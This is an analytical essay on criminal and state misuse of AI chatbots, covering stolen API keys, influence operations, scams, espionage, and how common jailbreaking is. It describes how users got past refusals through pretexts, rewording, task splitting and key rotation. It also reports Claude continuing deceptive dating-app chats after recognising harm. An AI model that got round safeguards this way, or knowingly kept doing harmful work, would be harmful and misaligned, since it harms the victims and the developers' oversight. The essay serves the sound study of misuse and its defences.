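According to Anthropic, thieves can resell a stolen key, use it to get computing power at the owner's expense, and disguise their activity as the owner's. One French-speaking hacktivist, a hacker with political motives, attacked European parties and media organisations for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that its requests would blend in with the owners' normal traffic.

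If a company makes 100,000 requests a day and a thief adds 500, the thief's requests are about 0.5% of the total, on an account with a long history of legitimate use. If the AI company finds the misuse, banning the account would punish the victim. The AI company can cancel the stolen key instead, but a thief with more keys can switch to another.

Stolen access weakens the safeguards that depend on knowing who the user is, including account histories, identity checks and bans. It doesn't stop the model from refusing or a classifier from blocking a request, so the thief may still need a pretext. Spreading a job across several keys also makes task splitting harder to detect.

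Attackers now look for these keys. Check Point Research describes Bissa Scanner, an operation with more than 900 confirmed break-ins, which searched victims' files for keys to Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI services. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters had used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Some of the stolen keys reach resellers, who sell discounted access and replace each key when its allowance runs out. Not all the resellers' customers are criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that some platforms from which attackers steal keys are popular with people whose countries censor AI services.

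The customers can also become victims. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG‑50021 advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. A customer who boasted on a forum about jailbreaking Claude through this service would have been wrong about which model had complied, which is another reason to be careful with forum posts that name a product.

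Attackers can also get anonymous access without stealing anything. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes software that opens accounts automatically, gets past bot checks, and cancels paid subscriptions immediately after registration. Other programs combine many accounts so that a group can share them. Google observed hackers linked to China using or trying to use such tools. It suggests that AI companies look for the network traces that shared-access services leave.

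### Microsoft's case against Storm‑2139

In December 2024, Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against ten unidentified people accused of stealing customers' keys to its Azure OpenAI Service. It had discovered in late July that people were using the keys to generate prohibited content. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that they had copied the keys from public websites.

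Microsoft announced in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that it had identified four of the developers in a network it calls Storm‑2139. They were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Information Security Buzz describes three levels in the network: creators who built tools to bypass safeguards, providers who distributed the tools, and users who generated content with them.

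The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, says the content included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Researchers would be unlikely to find this kind of misuse in logs from coding agents, however many they collected.

Unlike an advertisement or an anonymous log, Microsoft's lawsuit had to contain specific claims that the defendants could challenge, such as the claim that one of them controlled a particular website, the code for a tool called de3u and stolen customer keys. These are one side's allegations, and Microsoft had an interest in blaming the thieves rather than its own safeguards. If its account is right, the network's end users did not have to find a key or invent a jailbreak, because other members had done both for them.

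## What AI developers say they have disrupted

AI developers can read conversations that criminals would never publish, including the requests their models refused. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use this access to investigate misuse and publish some of the cases. The reports cover romance scams, propaganda and weapons research as well as hacking, so they cover some of what is missing from the coding logs that Cisco Talos found. But each company chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot read the conversations.

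### How investigators build a case

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators detect suspicious activity, examine what the user did, attribute the activity to someone if the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. They then use the findings to improve the safeguards and, where relevant, share them with governments, other companies and the public.

One investigation in Anthropic's September 2026 report began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner. The tip led to a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who used Claude to write pro-Russian material for a local radio station. This person also used Claude to write staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and to score employees' articles to help decide whom to dismiss. Anthropic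 removed the account and built automated checks for similar behaviour.

Companies also give each other leads. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead behind *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), which describes a Cambodian network that ran investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned user who had come back, and Anthropic then found someone in Kenya using Claude to write political posts that looked like the opinions of ordinary citizens, in batches of exactly 50.

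Developers usually identify who is behind an operation by combining chatbot conversations with outside evidence. On 11 September 2025, a group of supposedly independent news sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic found that about 70 such sites shared hosting, and traced them to one Claude account and a French advertising agency, LKM Company. It could not establish which customers had paid for the articles.

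Language can also hint at a campaign's origin. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) cites as evidence an article that called a former German government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. The phrase suggests a machine translation from one of those languages, but it does not identify the author. OpenAI had stronger evidence of a Russian origin for the accounts it banned, whose users wrote prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any sign of it.

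The companies often state how sure they are. OpenAI found that an account in one Chinese propaganda operation had posted the same images as accounts in an earlier one, but did not consider this enough to prove a connection. Anthropic had only low confidence that a user who tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security.

### Influence operations and the Breakout Scale

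Both companies rate covert propaganda on the six-category Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. In Category One, the material stays within one community on one platform. In higher categories, it has spread to more platforms and reached more people outside the operation's own accounts.

| Operation | Developer | Category | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Anthropic | One | Stayed within its own network on one platform |
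| LKM's news sites | Anthropic | Two | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, with little sign of real readers |
| Invented news for rural Bangladesh | Anthropic | Three | Matching videos on several platforms, but no wider audience found |
| International Burke Institute (Russian) | OpenAI | Three, lower end | Few views for most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
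| Central African radio | Anthropic | Four | Daily FM broadcasts, repeated by local news outlets |
| Social Research Center (Russian) | OpenAI | Five | Operators said news outlets had repeated false stories |

The ratings are not quite comparable. OpenAI describes Category Three as activity on several platforms with some signs of reaching real audiences. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three even though it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that carried the videos. Anthropic put a Malaysian operation with about a thousand fake accounts in Category Two, although that operation seems to have had the same result.

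The International Burke Institute claimed to be an Israeli expert community and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Its website had an index of national "sovereignty" that presented Russia favourably. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the articles. OpenAI reports no jailbreak, and a chatbot would not normally refuse to write a short post about an article.

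According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), two clusters of accounts, probably from China, also wrote social media posts. One blamed data centres for higher electricity prices, and the other criticised US tariffs. OpenAI found no evidence that the posts had meaningful reach. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also describes more practical help, including code to automate logging in to several social networks.

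OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* gave the Social Research Center a much higher rating. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that reached Category Five. Russian operators ran the centre through an invented person called Mia Clark and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre employed local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what it published seemed to be their own research. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, though they also used it to create fake leaked documents.

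The scale therefore measures how far an operation got rather than how much the AI helped. Staff who report to a superior also have a reason to exaggerate their success, so OpenAI needed evidence from outside the conversations to support such a high rating.

An Iranian operation in the same report used AI more directly to reach the press. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the operation used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles. Getting an editor to publish an article achieves more than posting it on a fake website, but it doesn't show that readers changed their minds.

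OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has the best evidence on what AI-written text adds. Some posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. A chatbot can therefore help an operation produce more posts without giving it an audience.

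### Scams run partly by chatbots

OpenAI divides scams into three steps: making contact (the "ping"), provoking a strong emotion (the "zing") and taking the money (the "sting"). In a case it named Date Bait, a network that very probably operated from Cambodia targeted young Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating agency and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining.

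The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to the messaging service Telegram. There, people using ChatGPT took over some of the conversation and persuaded the men to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers also asked ChatGPT for daily reports that listed each victim with a "kill" value, their estimate of how much they could take from him in a final payment. A few users gave their occupation as scammer when they asked for tax advice.

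OpenAI reports no jailbreak or refusal in this case. At the start of its account, it says the network probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. Later, it says more cautiously that the scammers may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, which it could not verify. In one letter, the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but it was worth roughly $1,200.

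In another case, False Witness, scammers offered to recover money that people had lost to fraud. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, but also to invent at least six law firms and produce fake membership cards for lawyers. They told victims they would charge nothing until the money was recovered, then asked for fees and deposits in advance. OpenAI again reports no jailbreak. The FBI and at least one real law firm had publicly warned about the scam. These warnings are good evidence that it existed and targeted real people, but they don't show how much ChatGPT contributed.

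Anthropic's September report also describes a larger operation, in which a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps, advertised their users as real people, and depended on Claude to hold the conversations. In two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 characters who talked to at least 25,000 people. It wrote about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 for each of those 25,000.

About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow customers on social media. This helped convince suspicious customers that all the profiles were real. Customers bought in-app coins to keep talking. Anthropic gives no total for their losses.

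The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation revealed how the studio made its money. Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, for example when a customer mentioned a serious illness, but answered in character anyway. The disguised purpose explains why Claude did not refuse most of the work, but not why it continued when it had recognised the harm.

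### Espionage and extortion

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG‑1002, that had used Claude to do much of the work. Anthropic now says that this use of AI has spread to every class of attacker it investigates, partly because anyone can download free software that organises AI agents to carry out a break-in.

One of its main examples is GTG‑20006, a Russian espionage group that Anthropic connects to Midnight Blizzard, a known state hacking group. GTG‑20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in military drones.

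The group's most unusual use of Claude was to keep its malware hidden. AI agents checked whether security products could detect the malware. If one could, the agents changed, rebuilt and retested the program until none could. Defenders normally make espionage harder by learning to recognise an attacker's tools, which forces the attacker to write new ones. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", automation reverses this advantage.

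The group also used AI to register domains, send phishing emails and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It broke into at least three companies that manage hotel Wi‑Fi to redirect guests to pages offering malware. It stole email from at least eight organisations and copied the account database of a North African government agency, which held more than 300,000 national identity records. Anthropic does not report any jailbreak, pretext or refusal, so it is hard to tell whether the safeguards failed or the requests looked harmless.

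Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG‑50014, hacked companies for money. They broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, they stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and put it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. Anthropic does not report how much anyone paid.

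One member also claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from companies the group had broken into and extorted. A real bounty payment therefore does not prove that the recipient is honest, which is another difficulty for safeguards that check for authorization.

A Chinese-speaking group, GTG‑10007, used agents to look for unknown flaws in security products. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Agents also collected documents from public US military websites on a schedule, without supervision. The group targeted about 50 organisations and took personal data from an education company and a Southeast Asian government agency.

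### Biological research by users in blocked countries

Anthropic also published five cases of biological research that it considered potentially dangerous, and says it knows of no other company that has done this. The research could lead to medicines as well as weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions because the people involved were working scientists and it does not assert that they intended harm.

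In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily or evade immunity. A military institute was going to carry out the research, although the application looked like civilian work. Investigators traced the request to a platform that provided models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service.

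Because their customers disliked refusals, the platform's developers sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model instead. Claude later wrote much of the code for an improved version of this system. The developers had described the job as reducing excessive refusals, which many legitimate companies also want to do.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among Anthropic's weakest models. The company says its classifiers prevented the use of its stronger models for this work, and it estimates that Claude mainly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design.

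The other three cases got past the classifiers. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. The classifiers allowed it because the work focused on weakening the virus. Two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, some of which might have become painkillers. This work was outside the purpose of Anthropic's classifier, which the company had designed to stop novices from making known weapons.

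None of the five cases includes evidence of a weapon or an injury. They show that scientists in state programs will go to some trouble to use American models for sensitive research, but they don't show that the models made anyone more dangerous. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

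### What users did after a refusal

Models refused requests in several of the published cases, and users responded in different ways. The table shows cases from OpenAI's February report and Anthropic's September report.

| User and goal | What the model refused | What the user did next |
|---|---|---|
| Person linked to Chinese police; attack the reputation of Japan's prime minister (OpenAI) | To plan the campaign | Apparently ran it without ChatGPT |
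| Central African radio operator; spread pro-Russian material (Anthropic) | To name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them | Attributed the claims to anonymous sources |
| Turkish company; manipulate Malaysian politics (Anthropic) | Parts of an invented dossier on a politician | Negotiated milder wording |
| Chinese police academy student; monitor citizens (Anthropic) | To produce a weekly report on unrest | Asked again and got guidance naming ten people to control |
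| Iranian malware developer; spy on people in Iran (Anthropic) | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Divided the work into small programming tasks |
| Weapons developers in Yemen; build guided missiles (Anthropic) | Many requests | Hid the purpose and spread the work across sessions |

These are mostly pretexts, rewording and task splitting, as in the logs that Talos studied. The refusals still had some effect. The radio operator had to drop the names, and naming someone as a militant could lead to that person's arrest or death. But in most of these cases, the refusal blocked the most openly harmful part of a job and the user could continue with the rest.

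The Yemeni group ran several copies of Claude at once, using one to write guidance software, another to do research and a third to review the code. Its members then test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours they were asking Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon.

Some requests are hard to refuse. A purchasing manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers, request prices and write documents for goods that the Russian military could use. In Anthropic's view, each request looked mundane on its own. The manager's private reports to a director openly described the arrangement as a way around European trade controls. Safeguards that examine an account's whole history could connect those reports with the price requests.

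### Whether AI speeds up attacks or runs them

Developers used to stress that criminals were adding AI to their existing methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives the example of a scam network that wanted to be more efficient and make fewer mistakes, and contrasts such use with building new methods around AI. Anthropic's September 2026 report goes further, claiming that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations it describes.

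The two claims are compatible. Anthropic agrees that the attacks were familiar and relied on stolen passwords, phishing and outdated software. The difference was that AI did the work, which lets an attacker try the same methods on many more targets.

Anthropic's cases also vary in how much the AI did. Some people used Claude as a programming assistant. GTG‑20006 had it run commands on victims' systems, while a person chose each target. At the other extreme, groups left agents running for hours or days to search for weaknesses and steal data, though people still chose the targets and decided how to make money. A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so more automation does not necessarily mean more harm.

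The evidence for greater speed is fairly good. Anthropic can see when a session began, when the agent found a password and when it copied the data, and it describes one case in which a single stolen token led to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. It is harder to know how long the same people would have needed without AI, because experienced extortion groups already had automated tools and Anthropic does not compare these break-ins with similar ones the same groups carried out before using Claude.

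Anthropic's claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" has weaker support. GTG‑20006 appears to be part of an experienced state espionage service. Two members of GTG‑10007 were computing students, and one of them had interned at a security company. The weapons developers already had expertise and hardware. A better example is the French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign using stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. But the hacktivist had written a custom scanner and found a previously undocumented flaw with Claude's help, and Anthropic gives no independent measure of how skilled they were beforehand.

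The novices in Talos' logs struggled to improve their tools, which also suggests that skill still matters. But Talos saw careless attackers and Anthropic selected notable ones, so neither sample can show how much AI helps an average criminal.

### Reasons for doubt, and outside evidence

Anthropic acknowledges that its September cases are not typical misuse, so they cannot show which kinds of misuse are common. Its study of 832 banned accounts is better for counting them, but it also covers only people the company caught.

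Outsiders also cannot check what a model did, because both companies publish summaries, diagrams and a few quotations but not complete conversations. Publishing complete conversations could expose victims and teach other criminals, which is a good reason to withhold them from the public but a weaker reason to withhold them from an independent examiner who has agreed to keep them confidential.

Both companies have commercial interests in what they report. In its September report, Anthropic accuses competitors as well as criminals. It says that between May and July 2026 Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to collect more than 151 million exchanges with Claude for training its own models. OpenAI's June report is about propaganda against data centres, which OpenAI needs for its business. But OpenAI acknowledges that many people have sincere concerns about electricity prices, and that the Chinese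 accounts were trying to exploit those concerns.

Anthropic also says it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and credits the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence for the safeguards than it seems, because attackers had much less time to misuse Fable 5 than to misuse Opus or Sonnet. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026, but Anthropic first released Fable 5 in June and suspended it for part of that month. The report would also leave out any misuse of the new models that Anthropic did not detect.

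Some of what the companies disclose is embarrassing, which makes it more believable, because a company that wanted only to advertise its safeguards would have left it out. Anthropic admits that Claude helped a Chinese state security bureau across many sessions without any safeguard intervening. It also describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards and to remove a check for a warrant.

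Outside evidence supports parts of several cases. Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on the hotel Wi‑Fi technique that GTG‑20006 used. All Eyes on Wagner had reported that the Wagner Group created and funded the Central African radio station in 2017, and it independently confirmed the identities of people in the network. In another investigation, Anthropic banned an account that appeared to belong to S2T, a surveillance company. Anthropic found that the account's work closely matched a company brochure that the journalists' network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023.

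This evidence confirms that the attackers existed and that their methods were real. It is much weaker evidence of how much of the work AI did, which is the most disputed part. The Mexican government break-in and the criminal chatbot Xanthorox are exceptions, because outside security companies examined the attacker's files in the first case and tested the chatbot in the second. Influence operations are also easier to check than break-ins. For example, anyone can read the Burke Institute's articles and compare them with the originals.

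### What a ban achieves

A banned user may open another account. The operator of the platform for life scientists returned within days of Anthropic's ban, and within weeks was using new identities to develop the platform further. The person behind the Bangladeshi operation rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection.

The cost of a ban depends on how quickly the user returns and how long the next account lasts. If an account lasts d days before the developer bans it, and the user needs r days to open another, the share of time lost is:

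r / (d + r)

For example, someone who keeps each account for 60 days and needs three days to replace it is without an account about 5% of the time. If the developer detects each new account after three days, that share rises to 50%. Recognising a returning user quickly can therefore matter more than the ban, which is why both companies study how banned users behave. The formula leaves out the work a user loses with the account, but many groups in Anthropic's report kept their instructions and records in files they could reuse.

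Users can also switch models. The person who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI found that the wider Chinese program ran models on its own computers. OpenAI (2025) also described a Russian propaganda operation that returned after an earlier ban and used several companies' AI tools. Its main X account for African audiences had only 172 followers.

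Some products keep working without the developer's model. The Malian surveillance system ran entirely on local computers and used a local model to write its reports on people. Anthropic could stop the consultant from improving the system with Claude, but not the intelligence service from using it. The Yemeni group had also built simulation software that did not need Claude.

Detecting misuse early prevents more harm. Anthropic banned the S2T account while the surveillance platform was still a pilot, and found no evidence that the company had used the later stages against anyone. Anthropic also removed LKM's account before the agency's news sites had built a real audience. A developer can sometimes see an influence operation while people are still planning it, whereas a social network usually sees only the finished posts.

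Sharing information also makes it harder for banned users to move to another company. Anthropic told other developers about the dating-app studio, which used those developers' models to suggest replies and edit pictures. A ban by one company would have left the rest of the business in place. But this cooperation cannot stop someone from using a model they have downloaded.

### Alerting the authorities

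OpenAI shared information about the Cambodian scam network with the relevant authorities, and Anthropic did the same for several of its cyber and weapons cases. Unlike a developer, the police can seize money and arrest people, and they might also be able to warn victims. The Date Bait scammers' daily reports listed the people they were still defrauding and the amount they hoped to take next, so a quick warning could have prevented some of the final payments. OpenAI does not report any arrests in its two February scam cases or say whether anyone warned the victims.

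This is harder when a case crosses borders. The Date Bait scammers were probably in Cambodia, their victims were in Indonesia, and the company with the evidence was in the United States. In several surveillance cases described by Anthropic, the users apparently worked for the police or an intelligence service. Reporting them to the authorities in their own country would accomplish nothing and might reveal what the developer knew.

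Mistakenly reporting a user to the police can also do more damage than mistakenly banning them. Someone who loses an account may be able to appeal, but a police investigation can lead to job loss or arrest. Talos could not always tell criminals from legitimate security testers, even with full logs. Anthropic withheld the biologists' names because it thought identifying them could expose them to harm. Developers therefore need stronger evidence to report a user to the police than to close an account, especially when the requests could have come from someone doing an ordinary job.

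## How common jailbreaking is, and how it is measured

The prevalence of jailbreaking is the share of real conversations, users or accounts in which it occurs in a given period. Calculating it requires a count of jailbreaks and a count of all the conversations, users or accounts that could have included one. Most published figures lack at least one of these counts. Developers' case reports and attack success rates don't show how common jailbreaking is.

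### Conversations that people agreed to share

Outsiders cannot read most people's conversations with ChatGPT or Claude, so researchers have offered free chatbots to users who let them publish the conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about 1.04 million ChatGPT conversations, collected from roughly 205,000 internet addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations that visitors to the researchers' website had with 25 models between April and August 2023.

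*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combines both collections with four smaller ones, two of them from a hackers' conference. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues checked part of WildChat by hand. For *ToxicChat* (2023), Lin, Wang and colleagues labelled 10,166 opening messages that people had sent to Vicuna, a downloadable model that Zheng and colleagues' website also offered.

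| Researchers | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | User messages that at least one of two toxicity filters flagged | 10.5% of user messages |
| Zheng and colleagues | Conversations with any message that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged | 5.4% of conversations |
| Creo and colleagues | Conversations in which a filter rated the user's side as toxic | 5.0% of conversations |
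| Lin and colleagues | Opening messages that people judged to be deliberate tricks | 1.75% of opening messages |
| Zhao and colleagues | Uses of seven well-known jailbreak prompts | About 0.95% of conversations, if each use was in a separate one |
| Piet and colleagues | Universal jailbreaks that people confirmed by hand | 0.27% of sampled prompts |

The highest share is about 38 times the lowest, mostly because the researchers counted different things. The top three rows measure toxic language. In WildChat, 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged were sexual, and many people who write such messages are not trying to get past a safeguard. A request for a phishing email, meanwhile, may contain nothing toxic. When Lin and colleagues tested OpenAI's tool on messages they had labelled as jailbreaks, it flagged only 10.5% of them. A count based on that tool therefore misses most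 jailbreaks and includes many other conversations.

Zheng and colleagues count any conversation with a flagged user message as a jailbreak attempt. By this measure, attempts made up 2.3% of conversations with GPT‑3.5 Turbo and 22.8% of those with the larger of two Vicuna models. But Vicuna had no safety training, so its users had little to bypass. The tenfold difference probably reflects who chose each model and what they wanted from it. Some visitors also seem to have used scripts to submit batches of similar prompts, and the count includes duplicates.

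Creo and colleagues define a jailbreak as any conversation that produces harmful content, whatever the user intended. But they counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak only when both sides were toxic (36,288 cases), and as a failed one when only the user's side was (73,941). If a polite user got a harmful answer, they counted the conversation as normal. They found that jailbreaks were no more complex than ordinary conversations and concluded that attackers and defenders were not in an escalating arms race. This conclusion is hard to accept on their evidence, because many of the conversations they counted as jailbreaks may have been ordinary ones about sex.

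The lower rows come closer to what most people mean by jailbreaking, but each leaves something out. Lin and colleagues looked only at opening messages, all from two weeks in spring 2023, so they could not have found attacks that escalate over several turns. Their label also covers failed attempts. *CourtGuard* (2026), which includes an audit of these labels, found that such cases cause disagreement. When the chatbot refuses a jailbreak, someone judging the prompt would still call it an attack, while someone judging the answer would find nothing wrong.

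Zhao and colleagues searched for prompts already circulating online, so their count of 9,845 uses excludes prompts that people wrote for themselves. At most 1,297 people, or 0.6% of the addresses, used one of the seven prompts. The prompt sent most often, for sexual content, was used by 211 people, about 18 times each. The prompt with the most users, "Do Anything Now", was used by 531 people, about four times each. A few persistent people can therefore greatly raise the share of conversations that contain a jailbreak prompt while hardly changing the share of users who send one.

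To get clean examples for training a detector, Piet and colleagues had another model answer each WildChat prompt, ran the answers through OpenAI's moderation tool, and read the 1,200 prompts whose answers it flagged. They found 54 universal jailbreaks and kept 19,650 prompts as harmless. The resulting jailbreak rate of 0.27% leaves out jailbreaks written for a single request and any that failed on the second model, so it is better understood as a minimum for that sample.

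None of these shares applies directly to paying customers. Users of both websites were anonymous and did not need an account, so they did not risk losing one. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) suggests that this anonymity makes jailbreak attempts more common than on OpenAI's own platform. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions in which users probed and compared models, often starting with adversarial or explicit prompts. Jailbreak attempts were probably less common among ordinary customers at the time than in these collections. Criminal use may still have been more common than the collections indicate, because a careful fraudster would avoid a website that publishes its users' conversations.

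### Prompts shared in online communities

An early study, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat service Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. It identified 1,405 of these (9.3%) as jailbreaks. Of the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts, 803 (11%) had shared at least one jailbreak.

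These percentages depend heavily on where the researchers looked. They counted all 225 prompts from a Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking as jailbreaks, but only 25 of 3,930 from the website AIPRM. Leaving out AIPRM would raise the overall share from 9.3% to 12.3%. Reddit's largest ChatGPT forum had more than 163,000 posts in the period, but the researchers collected prompts only from posts with a jailbreak tag, so all 176 were jailbreaks.

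Shen and colleagues identified jailbreaks largely by tags that users had chosen. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed closely about which were jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues later reviewed 2,674 entries that the dataset listed as jailbreaks and kept about 900. They excluded 1,036 as role-play prompts, many of them long stories designed to produce explicit content. Those prompts might still be jailbreaks, but Piet and colleagues kept only prompts that could be reused for other prohibited requests.

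The number of shared prompts is also a poor measure of how often people used them, because one prompt might have thousands of users and another none. Shen and colleagues' data are more useful as a history of how jailbreaks spread. Until August 2023 people shared most of them on Reddit and Discord, and from September about three-quarters or more appeared on prompt-sharing websites. Zhao and colleagues found exact copies of online prompts in WildChat, which confirms that people were using prompts they found online.

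### Posts on criminal forums

Security companies count discussions on cybercrime forums, whose users are more likely to be criminals than chatbot users in general. KELA (2025) reported that mentions of malicious AI tools on these forums tripled in 2024. SiliconANGLE (2025), covering the same research, reported that discussions of jailbreaking rose by 52%. These percentages don't show how many posts there were, since a 52% rise could be from 100 to 152 or from 100,000 to 152,000.

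Companies that publish totals report very different numbers because they count different things. Group-IB found 251 requests or sales listings related to jailbreaks on dark web forums in the first nine months of 2025, almost twice as many as in all of 2024. Flashpoint counted more than 22 million posts in the first half of 2026, but it included any post that discussed or advertised AI for criminal purposes.

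*Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, reports that more than 77% of about 7,400 AI-related posts on criminal forums concerned ways around the restrictions on public models. This figure doesn't measure how many of the people posting had jailbroken a chatbot.

Academic researchers have the same difficulty choosing what to count, but they usually publish their search terms. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) analysed 97,895 discussion threads from November 2022 to December 2025 in the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's forum archive. Its search terms included "model", "prompt" and "Gemini", which could also match threads about a phone model, a prompt delivery or a star sign. Readers can see the terms and allow for such false matches, which is harder with a company's unexplained total.

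Even a complete count of posts would be a poor measure of how common jailbreaking is. People who fail may ask for help in several places, while people who succeed have no need to post, so better safeguards could increase the number of posts. News also affects the number of posts. BI.ZONE saw a surge from December 2025 to January 2026 and attributed it to the release of models such as Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Flashpoint found that criminals were increasingly running AI tools on their own computers and relying less on public criminal networks. If that continues, posts could become rarer while criminal use of AI grows.

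Many posts also describe things that don't work. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, describes early jailbreak material as largely noisy and unverified. The security company Bitsight searched forums, code repositories, messaging channels and marketplaces from July 2025 to July 2026 and found that some prompts from 2023 were still circulating. BI.ZONE says the malicious code people get from jailbroken models usually contains errors and fails to run, although skilled attackers can assemble working programs from the pieces.

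### Databases of incidents

Incident databases record cases in which AI has caused harm or could have done so. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs one that includes news about AI-enabled crime.

Counting such records can mislead because a single record may cover many attacks. One of its entries, OECD's *AI-Driven Cybercrime Causes 389% Surge in Ransomware Victims* (2026), summarises an annual report by the security company Fortinet and classifies it as an incident. The entry covers an unspecified number of attacks around the world, but would count the same as an entry about a single fraud. The summary, which is AI-generated, says that criminals' use of AI tools drove the increase in victims.

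Other data cast doubt on the size of that increase. Digital IT News' *KELA Report Shows Surge in Cybercrime Driven by AI Threats* gives KELA's figure of 7,549 ransomware victims in 2025, 45% more than the year before. The two companies may have counted different victims or different periods. Neither figure shows how many attacks involved AI, let alone a jailbroken chatbot.

A jailbreak is likely to reach an incident database only if someone discovers it, connects it to a harm and publicises it. A fraud victim usually cannot tell whether a chatbot wrote the email. These databases can help researchers find cases, but they omit the many conversations in which nothing went wrong, so researchers cannot use them to calculate a rate.

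### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

AI developers know how many conversations and accounts they have, so they could publish rates as well as counts. Anthropic's most detailed count comes from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. They do not give a rate, the total number of accounts banned, or the number of accounts Anthropic had. They also counted malicious use whether or not the user had to overcome a refusal, so the 832 is not a count of jailbreakers.

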